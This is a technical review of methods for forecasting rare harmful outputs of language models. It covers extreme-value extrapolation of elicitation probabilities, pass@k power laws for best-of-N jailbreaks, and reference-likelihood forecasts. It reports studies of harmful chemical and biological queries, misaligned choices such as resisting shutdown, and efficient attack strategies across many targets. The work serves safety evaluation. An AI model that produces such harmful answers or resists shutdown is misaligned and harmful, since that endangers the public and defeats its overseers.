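Suppose the 1-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 0.01% and the 1-in-1,000 query has one of 0.1%. The values of −log p are 9.21 and 6.91, so the second is 0.75 times the first. Multiplying by 0.75 for each of the next two tenfold steps gives 3.89 for the 1-in-100,000 query, or a probability of about 2%. With the printed sign, the forecast would be 99%. On the same line, about one query in 6.6 million has an elicitation probability above 10%.

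The aggregate risk in this example is much higher than 2%. If the model answers 100,000 such queries once each, the most dangerous 1% of them alone give about a 42% chance of at least one harmful answer. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is likely to produce a harmful answer.

### Forecasts of harmful answers

For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusal training wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out one piece of harmful information. The researchers removed queries that already contained the key term of the answer, since a real attacker wouldn't know it. They split the rest into test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared each forecast with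 the highest elicitation probability in the deployment set. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each.

Sampling thousands of answers to every query would have taken too much computation, so in most tests p was the probability that the model would give one fixed sentence as its answer, which takes a single pass of the model to calculate. In others, p was the probability of the key term alone, given the sentence up to that point. This second probability is higher, but it matters only if the attacker can write the start of the model's answer.

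The researchers' baseline, which they call the log-normal method, fits a bell curve to all the test scores and calculates the maximum that the curve implies. The table gives average errors on a logarithmic scale, where 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| What the forecast concerned | Measure | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed harmful sentence | Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
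| Key term of the harmful sentence | Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Fixed harmful sentence | Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned answer to a two-choice question | Worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned answer to a two-choice question | Behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

Jones and colleagues call the method accurate, although an error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Most forecasts were closer than that, with 72% of the worst-query forecasts and 86% of the misuse forecasts that went from 900 queries to 90,000 falling within a factor of ten of the true value. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a typical factor of more than 2,000. A developer with one test set can't tell whether its forecast is within a factor of ten or has one of these much larger errors.

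The Gumbel-tail method's average error for worst-query risk fell from 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the log-normal method's error hardly changed. The log-normal method uses every score, so ordinary queries dominate its fit, and adding more of them does little to improve its estimate of the highest scores. It underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method.

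The behaviour-frequency test came closest to the situation a developer would face. Jones and colleagues made a forecast only when the true share of queries above the threshold was less than 1/n, where n is the number of queries in the test set, so most test sets would contain no such query. Averaging the forecasts from many test sets reduced the error from 0.8 to 0.4, which suggests that about half of the error came from chance variation in which queries each test set contained.

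Aggregate risk was the only measure they forecast for as many as 500,000 queries. They had only 100,000 queries per substance, so they sampled these with replacement, which makes the true risk look slightly lower than it would be for 500,000 distinct queries.

### Sampled answers, misaligned choices and red-teaming

A model can give the same information in many wordings, so the probability of one sentence is a poor measure of how often the model gives that information. Jones and colleagues addressed this in a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or 500 answers per query where harmful ones were scarce, and counted an answer as harmful if it contained the key term anywhere.

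The average absolute logarithmic error for worst-query risk was 0.17 (0.12 elsewhere in the paper), compared with 0.47 for assuming that the deployment maximum would equal the test maximum. In 75% of cases where the highest elicitation probability was below 50% in the test set but above 50% in deployment, the forecast was also above 50%. A method that tends to overestimate can have a higher hit rate on this measure but also more false alarms. These deployments contained at most 10,000 queries, and the researchers kept only substances for which the highest rate in a first sample of 100 queries was below 50%. An answer can also contain the key term without being useful, and nobody tested whether any instructions worked.

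In another experiment, the researchers varied the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, generating about 100,000 of them for assistants in 21 fields, such as sales and medicine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered 107 questions that each offered an ordinary action and a misaligned one, such as resisting a shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer had an average absolute error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. Forecasting was easy when some system prompt in the test set already made the misaligned answer likely. On the other questions the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, so the advantage was small. The two methods performed about equally well on averages and similar summaries over ten questions at a time. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended use.

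The forecasts can also help a red team (people or models that look for failures) decide whether to buy many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. In 223 comparisons between Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet as query writers, Jones and colleagues picked the better choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more frequent winner. When the two choices differed by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79% of the time.

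### Is the tail really Gumbel?

Extreme value theory allows three families of distributions, and the method assumes the Gumbel family. Jones and colleagues justify this choice by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's average error falls linearly as the logarithm of computing power rises. They argue that taking the best of n queries is also a kind of optimisation, so −log p might follow a similar line. The analogy is a reason to try the Gumbel family but doesn't prove that it applies. They suggest that future work could test the fit of each family for every forecast.

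Estimating the tail's shape would take far more data than ten scores. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, studied the shape parameter ξ, which is positive for Fréchet tails, zero for Gumbel and negative for reversed Weibull. An estimate from k tail values has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k, or roughly 0.3 for ten values, so ten scores can't distinguish shapes of −0.3, 0 and 0.3. In the worked example, a shape of 0.3 with the same slope at the 1-in-1,000 query would raise the forecast for the 1-in-100,000 query from 2% to 14%, and a shape of −0.3 would lower it to 0.6%.

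A small sample gave a misleading result in Zhou's experiment, which measured the toxicity of text from Qwen2.5-3B with and without random noise added to the model's inputs. With 2,000 prompts, and therefore 100 values in the top 5%, the noise appeared to raise the shape from 0.69 to 0.97, and the fit passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the two shapes were nearly equal, at 0.907 and 0.916. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 between two models takes at least 1,570 tail values from each, or about 31,000 prompts per model.

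Even the larger sample gave the wrong family of distributions at first, because toxicity scores cluster near their maximum of 1. After Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, the shape parameters for four models lay between −0.18 and 0, close to the Gumbel value of 0, though the 95% intervals for two of the models excluded 0. This somewhat supports assuming a Gumbel tail when scores are on an unbounded scale, but Zhou studied a different behaviour and used a different scale from Jones and colleagues.

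A tail in the Gumbel family isn't necessarily straight at the sizes that matter. For normally distributed scores, a line through the 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 levels overestimates the 1-in-100,000 level. Only about one query in 500,000 exceeds that estimate.

### Noise from ten points

Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast's error into parts, one of which remains even when the tail is straight. The plot places the i-th highest of m test scores as if a share i/(m + 1) of all queries scored higher. That share is right on average, but its logarithm isn't, because taking logarithms gives more weight to cases where the share is very small. The highest test scores are typically rarer than the plot implies, so the fitted line rises too steeply on average and the forecast tends to be too high.

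This probably explains much of why Jones and colleagues underestimated the risk in only 34% of cases, and why their overestimates grew with the length of the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove the bias when the tail is straight. But with 44 test prompts and 891 deployment prompts, the typical error after correction is still as large as the gap between two prompts whose rarity differs by a factor of about 15, down from 25 before correction. Part of that error comes from chance in which prompts arrive in deployment, and no forecast can remove it.

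Schwarzer and Niekum warn against relying on a bias towards overestimates as a safety margin, because the size of the bias depends on the shape of the tail and other errors can outweigh it.

### Queries of a kind the test set lacks

Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that makes it far more dangerous than the rest. A test set of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such query, while 100,000 deployment queries will contain about ten. In that case, the ten highest test scores all come from ordinary queries, and the line fitted to them gives a forecast that is far too low. If the ordinary queries carry no information about the trick, no method that uses only their scores can do better.

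Schwarzer and Niekum looked for such failures on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They scored each prompt using the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, with 44 test prompts. For every model, the median forecast was too low at some deployment size. The largest shortfall for each model ranged from a factor of 5 to 246, with no clear trend by model size.

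Forty-four prompts is less than half of Jones and colleagues' smallest test set, and using more can improve the forecasts. For a similar score on Qwen3-0.6B, forecasts for ten times as many prompts were much too low on average with 1,000 test prompts but nearly right with 5,000. Forecasts of a toxicity classifier's score were too high at both sizes. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that this score flattens near its upper limit, beyond the range the test prompts cover. Changing the behaviour being scored may therefore change whether forecasts are too high or too low.

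They propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test part and a large deployment part, use the test part to forecast results on the deployment part, and fine-tune the model to reduce the forecast error. In one experiment, Qwen3-0.6B had to keep a password secret. This training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, and the highest chance of a leak fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. Training the model only to leak less cut the forecast error by a factor of less than 6.

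On the toxic prompts, the first attempts wrecked the models, most of whose replies became strings of asterisks. A gentler version cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and left ordinary replies intact. Schwarzer and Niekum also note that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking later in its reply. (They checked for late leaks in the password experiment and found none.)

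### When attackers change their queries

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source. They study attackers who don't adapt, but acknowledge that real attackers may adjust their queries to the model. They hope that future queries will resemble past ones for many risks, so a developer could build the test set from earlier use or a small trial release. They also suggest repeating the forecast during deployment, when the developer can refit the line as the highest elicitation probability rises.

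A small change in the source of queries can greatly change the worst one. If attackers replace 2 queries in every 100,000 with much more effective ones, the average query hardly changes, but a deployment of 100,000 queries has an 86% chance of including at least one of them. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources can be arbitrarily close by common measures of distance, including KL divergence, while their worst queries differ by any amount. When they drew the password test sets only from the mildest kind of prompt, the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

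Pernice and Aranguri add that the straight line may describe how harmfulness varies across a dataset's prompts more than how a model's outputs vary. In the misuse experiment, a single model wrote all 100,000 queries about a substance from one template. Queries from another writer might produce a different tail, even with the same model under test.

Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test set. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six factors of ten, which is twice the longest distance they tested on a logarithmic scale. They argue that forecasting for billions of queries takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but a curve in the tail or a missing kind of query can cause a larger error over the longer distance.

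### From queries to tasks

To apply the method to an agent, an evaluator would replace queries with tasks or targets, such as the separate files that Carlini and colleagues had a model search for bugs. The forecast would then be for the most vulnerable of many untested targets.

The evaluator would first need elicitation probabilities above zero for at least the ten best targets, because a rate of zero has no finite score. Jones and colleagues mostly used the model's probability of producing one short sentence, but a working exploit can take countless forms. At the $10 that AISI pays for an average hacking attempt, 100 attempts at each of 1,000 targets would cost $1 million, and if the model's success rate on a target were 1 in 10,000, all 100 attempts would still fail 99% of the time.

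Jones and colleagues suggest saving money by abandoning queries that look unlikely to reach the top ten, or by using importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu propose using estimates from their splitting method in the forecast. Angell and colleagues point to extreme value theory as a way to extend their estimates to unseen queries. Neither group has tested its method on agents.

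## How success grows with repeated attempts

Forecasts for unseen queries depend on how success rates vary from query to query. Similarly, the variation in success rates across tasks determines how many tasks a model solves when it gets many attempts at each. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over a set of tasks.

If c of n attempts at a task succeeded, the standard estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain a success:

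1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

This estimate is unbiased, but it needs at least k attempts at every task. Substituting c/n into the campaign formula works for any k, but it gives estimates that are too low on average and assigns zero probability to any task with no observed successes.

### Exponential for one task, a power law for many

For a single task, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. At p = 1%, it is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. Yet two research teams reported in 2024 that results for whole benchmarks often follow a much slower power law:

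−log(pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

When pass@k is close to 1, −log(pass@k) is nearly equal to the share of tasks still unsolved, so that share also falls as k^(−b).

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) re-examined both teams' data. In one set, Pythia models, a family of small open models, made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. The other had up to 10,000 attempts to jailbreak commercial models with each of 159 harmful requests. The exponent b was between 0.19 and 0.37 for mathematics and between 0.26 and 0.49 for text jailbreaks. For the largest Pythia model, the fitted curve gives a pass@k of 1.6% at one attempt, 47% at 100 and 87% at 10,000. On each individual problem or request, however, the curve was exponential, as the formula predicts.

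The two patterns are compatible because tasks differ in difficulty. After k attempts, the model has probably solved most tasks whose success rate is well above 1/k and few whose rate is well below it, so the unsolved share is close to the share of tasks with a rate below 1/k. This share falls slowly if many tasks have tiny rates, because each tenfold increase in k lets the model solve only some of them.

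Schaeffer and colleagues prove two theorems about this. The first starts from the density of success rates, which describes how common each rate is. If the density near zero is about C × p^(b−1), for positive constants C and b, the unsolved share follows a power law with exponent b. To see why, replace (1 − p)^k with e^(−kp), which is almost the same for small p, and substitute u = kp:

unsolved share ≈ ∫ C p^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp = C k^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C Γ(b) k^(−b)

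Γ is the gamma function, an extension of factorials to numbers that aren't whole.

The second theorem is the converse of the first. If −log(pass@k) follows a power law with exponent b for large k, the density of success rates near zero must be proportional to p^(b−1). This is because the unsolved share at each large k depends almost entirely on tasks with rates around 1/k or lower, so the whole curve determines how common small rates are. The proof assumes that the density behaves smoothly near zero and that no task has a rate of exactly zero.

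*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) sketches a proof that the unsolved share of a benchmark falls faster than any power of k, the number of attempts, if the density of per-attempt success rates vanishes quickly enough near zero. Llama 3 8B was an exception of this kind in the jailbreak data. Every request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, and the unsolved share did not follow a power law. Any finite benchmark without impossible tasks must eventually depart from a power law, once k is far above 1/p, where p is the per-attempt success rate on its hardest task.

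There is also no general reason for a new set of tasks to follow a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the pattern is common partly because benchmark designers choose tasks of varied difficulty and because researchers are more likely to notice a striking regularity.

### The beta distribution

*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had already used a beta distribution to model how success rates vary across a set of tasks. Bayesian evaluators use the same family of distributions as a prior for the success rate on a single task.

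With parameters α and β, the average success rate is α/(α + β). After j failures at every task, the tasks still unsolved are harder on average, and their success rates follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β + j. The next attempt therefore leaves a share (β + j)/(α + β + j) of them unsolved. Multiplying these shares over k attempts gives

unsolved share = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

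For large k this is close to [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × k^(−α), so α is the exponent of the power law.

If α = 0.3 and β = 3, the average success rate is 9% and the constant in front of k^(−0.3) is 1.34. About a third of the tasks are unsolved after 100 attempts and about 8% after 10,000, because each tenfold increase in attempts only halves the unsolved share. If every task had the average success rate of 9%, only about 1 in 14,000 would be unsolved after 100 attempts.

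Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used this model to predict how often jailbreaks succeed. They fitted α to n attempts at each of 159 harmful requests, then extended the curve from the last measured point:

unsolved share after N attempts ≈ unsolved share after n attempts × (n/N)^α

They tested three attack methods on two models, with two graders. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Putting each request's observed success rate into the campaign formula instead gave an average error of 12 points.

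The exponent can also change which attack looks more dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing letters and capitalization worked less often than a trained attack model on a single attempt, but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. Feng and colleagues' formula implies that risk grows slowly when α is small, although they write that it grows quickly. These results concern harmful text, and the forecasts cover only one factor of ten.

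### Why earlier fits mislead

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, tried to predict pass@k from far fewer attempts than k per task. The most common method measures pass@k for small k, plots −log(pass@k) against k on logarithmic scales, and extends a straight line. They object to it for several reasons:

- Ordinary regression treats the points as independent, but they all come from the same attempts. For a single task with both successes and failures, the estimate at one k determines the estimates at all the others.
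- The points have different amounts of noise, while ordinary regression assumes equal noise.
- The benchmark may not follow a power law, or may follow it only at values of k beyond the measured range.

The last problem can cause large errors. Suppose the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.05/k^0.1. The first term dominates when k is small, and a straight line on log-log axes through the values at 1 and 10 attempts predicts that 0.03% of tasks will be unsolved after 10,000 attempts. The true figure is 2%, almost all of it from the second term.

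Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a beta distribution instead of a line, which reduced the error in the exponent to about a tenth on artificial data. But they first calculated an observed success rate for each task and sorted these rates into bins, which Kazdan and colleagues found gives too much weight to very low rates. When Kazdan and colleagues drew true rates uniformly between 0 and 1, the fitted curve was visibly skewed towards zero. On real benchmarks, the method consistently underestimated pass@k for large k.

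Their own estimator works directly with the counts. For a task with s successes in n attempts, the probability of that record under a beta distribution is

C(n, s) × B(s + α, n − s + β)/B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). They multiply these probabilities over all tasks, choose the α and β that make the product largest, and calculate pass@k from the result. The formula allows for chance in each record, so five failures in a row count as weak evidence of a low rate and five hundred as strong evidence. It also allows a different number of attempts at each task.

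### Moving attempts to the hardest tasks

Kazdan and colleagues concentrate attempts on hard tasks, because tasks with low success rates determine pass@k when k is large. Each new attempt goes to the task with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the task with the fewest attempts. In effect, the model rotates through the unsolved tasks and returns to a solved one only after every task has a success.

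They support this with a calculation for a simpler estimator. If the true success rates were known, the best number of attempts at a task with success rate p would be proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)), where k is the number of attempts the evaluator is interested in. This is largest at p = 1/(2k), so an evaluator interested in 1,000 attempts should concentrate on tasks with a success rate of around 1 in 2,000. The formula assigns no attempts to impossible tasks, whereas the actual rule may assign most of its attempts to them. These attempts aren't entirely wasted, because an evaluator can only learn that a task is nearly impossible from repeated failures.

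The researchers tested the full method on programming contests, mathematics problems and harmful requests, using runs with 10,000 attempts per task as the reference. Its estimates came closest to the reference across models and datasets, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. Regression sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

A simulation measured the two improvements separately. It used 64 tasks, with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 256 attempts in total to predict pass@1,000. The table shows typical errors in percentage points, converted from the mean squared errors.

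| Fitting method | Equal attempts per task | More attempts at the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier binned fit | 17 | 5 |
| New fit to the counts | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Most of the gain came from the new fit. But an even spread of rates is a beta distribution with α = β = 1, so the new method was certain to have the right shape. On a real benchmark, the true rates may not follow a beta distribution, in which case the prediction may stay wrong however many attempts the evaluator makes.

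A method with a low average error can also be imprecise on a single small test. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) fitted mixtures of beta distributions to reasoning benchmarks. With five attempts at each of 30 mathematics problems, their 95% confidence intervals for results over 60 attempts were 25 to 30 percentage points wide. They recommend the direct estimate whenever every task has had at least k attempts.

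Rotating through the unsolved tasks, as Kazdan and colleagues do, also suits an attacker who would accept any of many targets. With α = 0.3 and β = 3, a first attempt at a new target succeeds 9% of the time, but the next attempt at a target that has survived 100 attempts succeeds only 0.3% of the time. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, prove that the best way to solve as many tasks as possible with independent attempts is to try each once in turn, drop the solved ones and repeat. Persisting with each task until it is solved is particularly inefficient when α is below 1, as it usually is, because the average number of attempts needed for a random task is then infinite.

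### An estimate for a task never yet solved

The fitted distribution also gives an estimate for a single task that the model has always failed. After n failures, the average success rate for such tasks is α/(α + β + n). With α = 0.3 and β = 3, the expected rate after 100 failures is 0.29%. The chance of at least one success is then about 18% in the next 100 attempts and 75% in the next 10,000. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) uses the same calculation for 57 problems, fitting the beta distribution to all of them and then updating it with each problem's record.

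The method's main attraction for an evaluator of hazardous tasks is that its prior comes from data. Tasks that the model solves once or twice in a hundred attempts show how common low success rates are, and the fitted curve extrapolates from these tasks to ones the model has never solved. An evaluator who looks at one unsolved task alone has only its failures and a prior that is largely a matter of choice.

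The estimate is reasonable only if the unsolved task resembles the others. Suppose an evaluator fits the curve to ordinary hacking exercises and applies it to an attack on a well-defended network. The fit can't show whether the attack belongs to the same distribution, and the evaluator may have included it because it is harder. The method also needs some successes. If the model fails every attempt at every task, the best fit sets every success rate to zero, so the predicted risk is zero for any number of attempts.

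### Impossible, or only very hard

A model that can't do a task produces the same record of failures as one that succeeds once in a million attempts. Which explanation the evaluator adopts then depends on the shape of the fitted tail. The table compares two sets of tasks. In the first, success probabilities follow the beta distribution above. In the second, 15% of tasks are impossible, and success probabilities for the rest follow a beta distribution with α = 0.45 and β = 3.75.

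| Attempts per task | Unsolved, no task impossible | Unsolved, 15% of tasks impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 91% |
| 10 | 63% | 61% |
| 100 | 33% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 8% | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 15% |

An evaluator with about a hundred tasks and up to a hundred attempts at each could not tell these two cases apart. Yet if a model has failed all of its first 100 attempts at a task, the chance that it succeeds at least once in the next 10,000 is 75% in the first case and 48% in the second, where almost half of the tasks still unsolved after 100 attempts are impossible.

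Kazdan and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which half the tasks were impossible and the model solved the other half 30% of the time. Their estimator overestimated pass@1,000 when attempts were spread equally across tasks, but quickly reached the correct value of one half when attempts were concentrated on unsolved tasks. This case is easy because no task has a success rate between zero and 30%. They also tried a statistical model with a separate group of tasks whose success rate is exactly zero. This allows for impossible tasks, but the evaluator still needs enough attempts to estimate what share of tasks are in that group, and a success rate far below one over the number of attempts can't be distinguished from zero.

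Estimates that don't allow for impossible tasks overstate the risk, while those that treat every unsolved task as impossible miss the ones that many more attempts would solve. Even the reference runs can't distinguish an impossible task from one with a success rate much below 1 in 10,000, and Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies need predictions for several orders of magnitude more attempts.

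These experiments cover mathematics, programming, academic questions and harmful text, and none of them measures an agent's success at a hazardous task. A reference run with 10,000 attempts at each of 100 hazardous tasks would cost $10 million at AISI's average of $10 per hacking attempt.

### Recognising a success

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of the k attempts works, even if nobody can tell which one. But repeated attempts help only a person who can test the results, because someone who has to pick one at random succeeds with probability p, however many attempts the model has made.

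Meir and colleagues show that trying each task in turn remains the best strategy even with an unreliable checker, provided its false-positive and false-negative rates add up to less than 1. But when successes are rare, most of the results the checker accepts may be false positives, as with an evaluator's grader. An attacker with a copy of the target software can run all the accepted results and keep the one that works. Checking a chemical recipe, however, might take weeks of laboratory work, in which case pass@k would greatly overstate what the attacker gains from more attempts.

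## Measuring the likelihood of a known solution

Fitting a curve to repeated attempts requires at least a few successes. An evaluator who already has a correct solution can instead calculate the probability that the model writes that solution, which requires no successes. This probability is called the reference likelihood.

To score a solution, the evaluator feeds in the task and the complete solution, and reads off the probability that the model gives to each token of the solution in turn. The reference likelihood is the product:

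P(solution) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × … × P(last token, given all the others)

The computer can measure the likelihood of a known solution in one pass because every token is available in advance, whereas a model that writes its own answer needs a separate step for each token.

If the grader would accept that exact text, the reference likelihood is a lower bound on the per-attempt success rate p, because p is the total probability of all outputs the grader accepts and the reference is one of them. The product must include the marker that ends the output, and the probabilities must reflect the sampling rules used in real attempts. Some rules discard unlikely tokens, which can make a solution impossible to sample even though the model gives it a positive probability.

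A run of failures gives an upper bound on p, and the likelihood of a known solution gives a lower bound, but the gap between them may be enormous. For example, ten thousand failures put p below about 3 in 10,000, while a reference solution with a likelihood of 7 in 10 billion puts p above that figure. The upper bound is then more than 100,000 times the lower bound.

### From smooth progress to a sudden jump

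Small improvements on each token multiply into large improvements on a whole solution. The table shows this for a solution of 200 tokens.

| Average probability per token | Probability of the whole solution | Chance of writing it at least once in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7 in 10 billion | under 1 in a million |
| 0.95 | 3.5 in 100,000 | 3.4% |
| 0.97 | 0.2% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 13% | over 99.9% |

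An evaluator who ran 1,000 attempts on each of these four models would probably see no successes from the first two and frequent successes from the last two. The per-token average would show steady progress across all four.

The average here is the geometric mean, the 200th root of the product of the token probabilities. An ordinary average can hide a single very unlikely token. If 199 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the other has a probability of one in a million, the ordinary average is 0.985, but the model writes the solution only about once in 7 million attempts.

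Researchers have argued about such jumps for years. In 2022 Wei and colleagues defined "emergent abilities" as those that larger models have and smaller ones lack, so that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. They assumed that a model's average error per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

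P(one correct token) = exp(−(N/c)^α), with α negative

An answer of L tokens is then entirely correct with roughly this probability raised to the power L. This assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which the researchers acknowledge is false. On an ordinary plot, the result stays near zero and then climbs steeply.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports tests of four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When every token had to be right, accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When the researchers counted the wrong tokens in the same outputs, progress was smooth. Using more test questions also showed that even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities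 appeared under two scoring rules, which were exact match and picking the right option in a multiple-choice question.

This is only partly reassuring for dangerous tasks. An exploit with one wrong token may not work at all, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters, and the rise from 7 in 10 billion to 0.2% is a real change in what the model can do. A smoother measure could help predict that rise.

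But smoother measures don't always produce smooth curves. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice exams during training. Performance began to rise only after the training loss (the model's average error in predicting text) fell below a threshold, even when the score was the probability of the correct answer. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that small models trained to add numbers fell into two separate groups, even when scored by their loss on the worst token. If a model's group depends on chance during training, one training run at each size may show a jump or hide one.

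However, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an analysis of two sets of models, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo themselves say that some abilities might really appear abruptly, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still calls the question contested.

### Forecasting pass rates from smaller models

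OpenAI had already tried to forecast an all-or-nothing score directly. Before GPT-4 finished training, the company predicted its pass rate on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the formula

−average of log(pass rate) = a × C^(−b)

where C is the computing power used in training, and a and b are positive constants. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

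The average of the logarithms of the pass rates is infinite if a model fails every attempt at even one problem. OpenAI therefore fitted the formula only to problems that every model had solved at least once in a large number of attempts, and noted that very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. So the forecast left out the problems most like a dangerous task that a model has never completed.

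Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, tried to measure low success rates. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a problem until r of them succeed, then estimates the success rate as r divided by the number of samples, K. They set r to 1 or 2 and usually capped K at 100,000. Easy problems need few samples, which leaves more computation for hard ones.

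The estimate r/K is the success rate that makes the observed results most likely, but it is too high on average. When the true rate p is 1 in 10,000, the estimate averages about nine times p with r = 1 and about twice p with r = 2, because occasional early successes give very large estimates. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) removes this bias but requires at least two successes.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models and used those with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the success rate of one with 2.4 billion. If each token's loss falls as a power of N and approaches zero, multiplying the token probabilities gives

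success rate ≈ exp(−c × N^(−α))

The logarithm of −log(success rate) should therefore decrease linearly with log N. The researchers fitted this line both to the average for each benchmark and to each problem separately.

| Benchmark | Measured | Forecast from the average | Forecast from separate problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
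| Working out dates | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Naming films from emoji | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The 0.05% error highlighted in the paper's abstract is the best of these results. The worst problem-by-problem forecast was off by 19%. The largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next one, so these are short extrapolations.

Hu and colleagues used reference likelihood to forecast success on individual problems that the smaller models solved too rarely for a line to be fitted. On easier problems, they measured how the success rate depended on the model's loss on the known solution. They then forecast that loss for each hard problem and converted it into a success rate. They stress that loss can't fully replace sampling, because the relationship between loss and success rate has to be measured first.

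The results were more worrying on a separate set of eight tasks, which required models to follow unusual patterns in their examples. On five of them, success rose faster than the formula predicts, so a line fitted to the smaller models would have underestimated the larger ones. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes had no successes in 100,000 samples. Hu and colleagues prove that success on a task with several necessary steps should rise more slowly than the formula predicts, because the hardest step eventually limits progress. They suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for solving a task, one of which improves faster and takes over as the model grows. This hypothesis fits the curves, but they tested it only loosely.

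### Three scaling laws for pass@k

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, compared reference likelihood with two more common ways of forecasting pass@k. They used copies of the Pythia models (14 million to 12 billion parameters) saved at different stages of training. Each copy made about 16,000 to 33,000 attempts at each of 128 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark and 128 harder competition problems from MATH.

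Each of their laws has a constant E, the part of −log(pass@k) that would remain no matter how good the model became. The researchers fitted E and the other constants separately for each k. The last two columns show the range of training compute, in factors of ten, over which the exponents stayed stable as the researchers removed the models trained with the most compute from the fit.

| Input | Formula for −log(pass@k) | Stable on GSM8K | Stable on MATH |
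|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute C | E + A/C^α | 1.5 to 2.5 | 3 |
| Parameters N and training tokens D | E + A/N^β + B/D^γ | 1.5 to 2.5 | 3 for β, 1 for γ |
| Reference likelihood G | E + A × (−log G)^κ | 5 | 2 |

The paper's text describes G as an average of log-likelihoods over the benchmark's problems, but its formula averages the probabilities themselves. A few short or easy solutions can determine almost the whole average of the probabilities, whereas the hardest solutions have the most influence on an average of logarithms.

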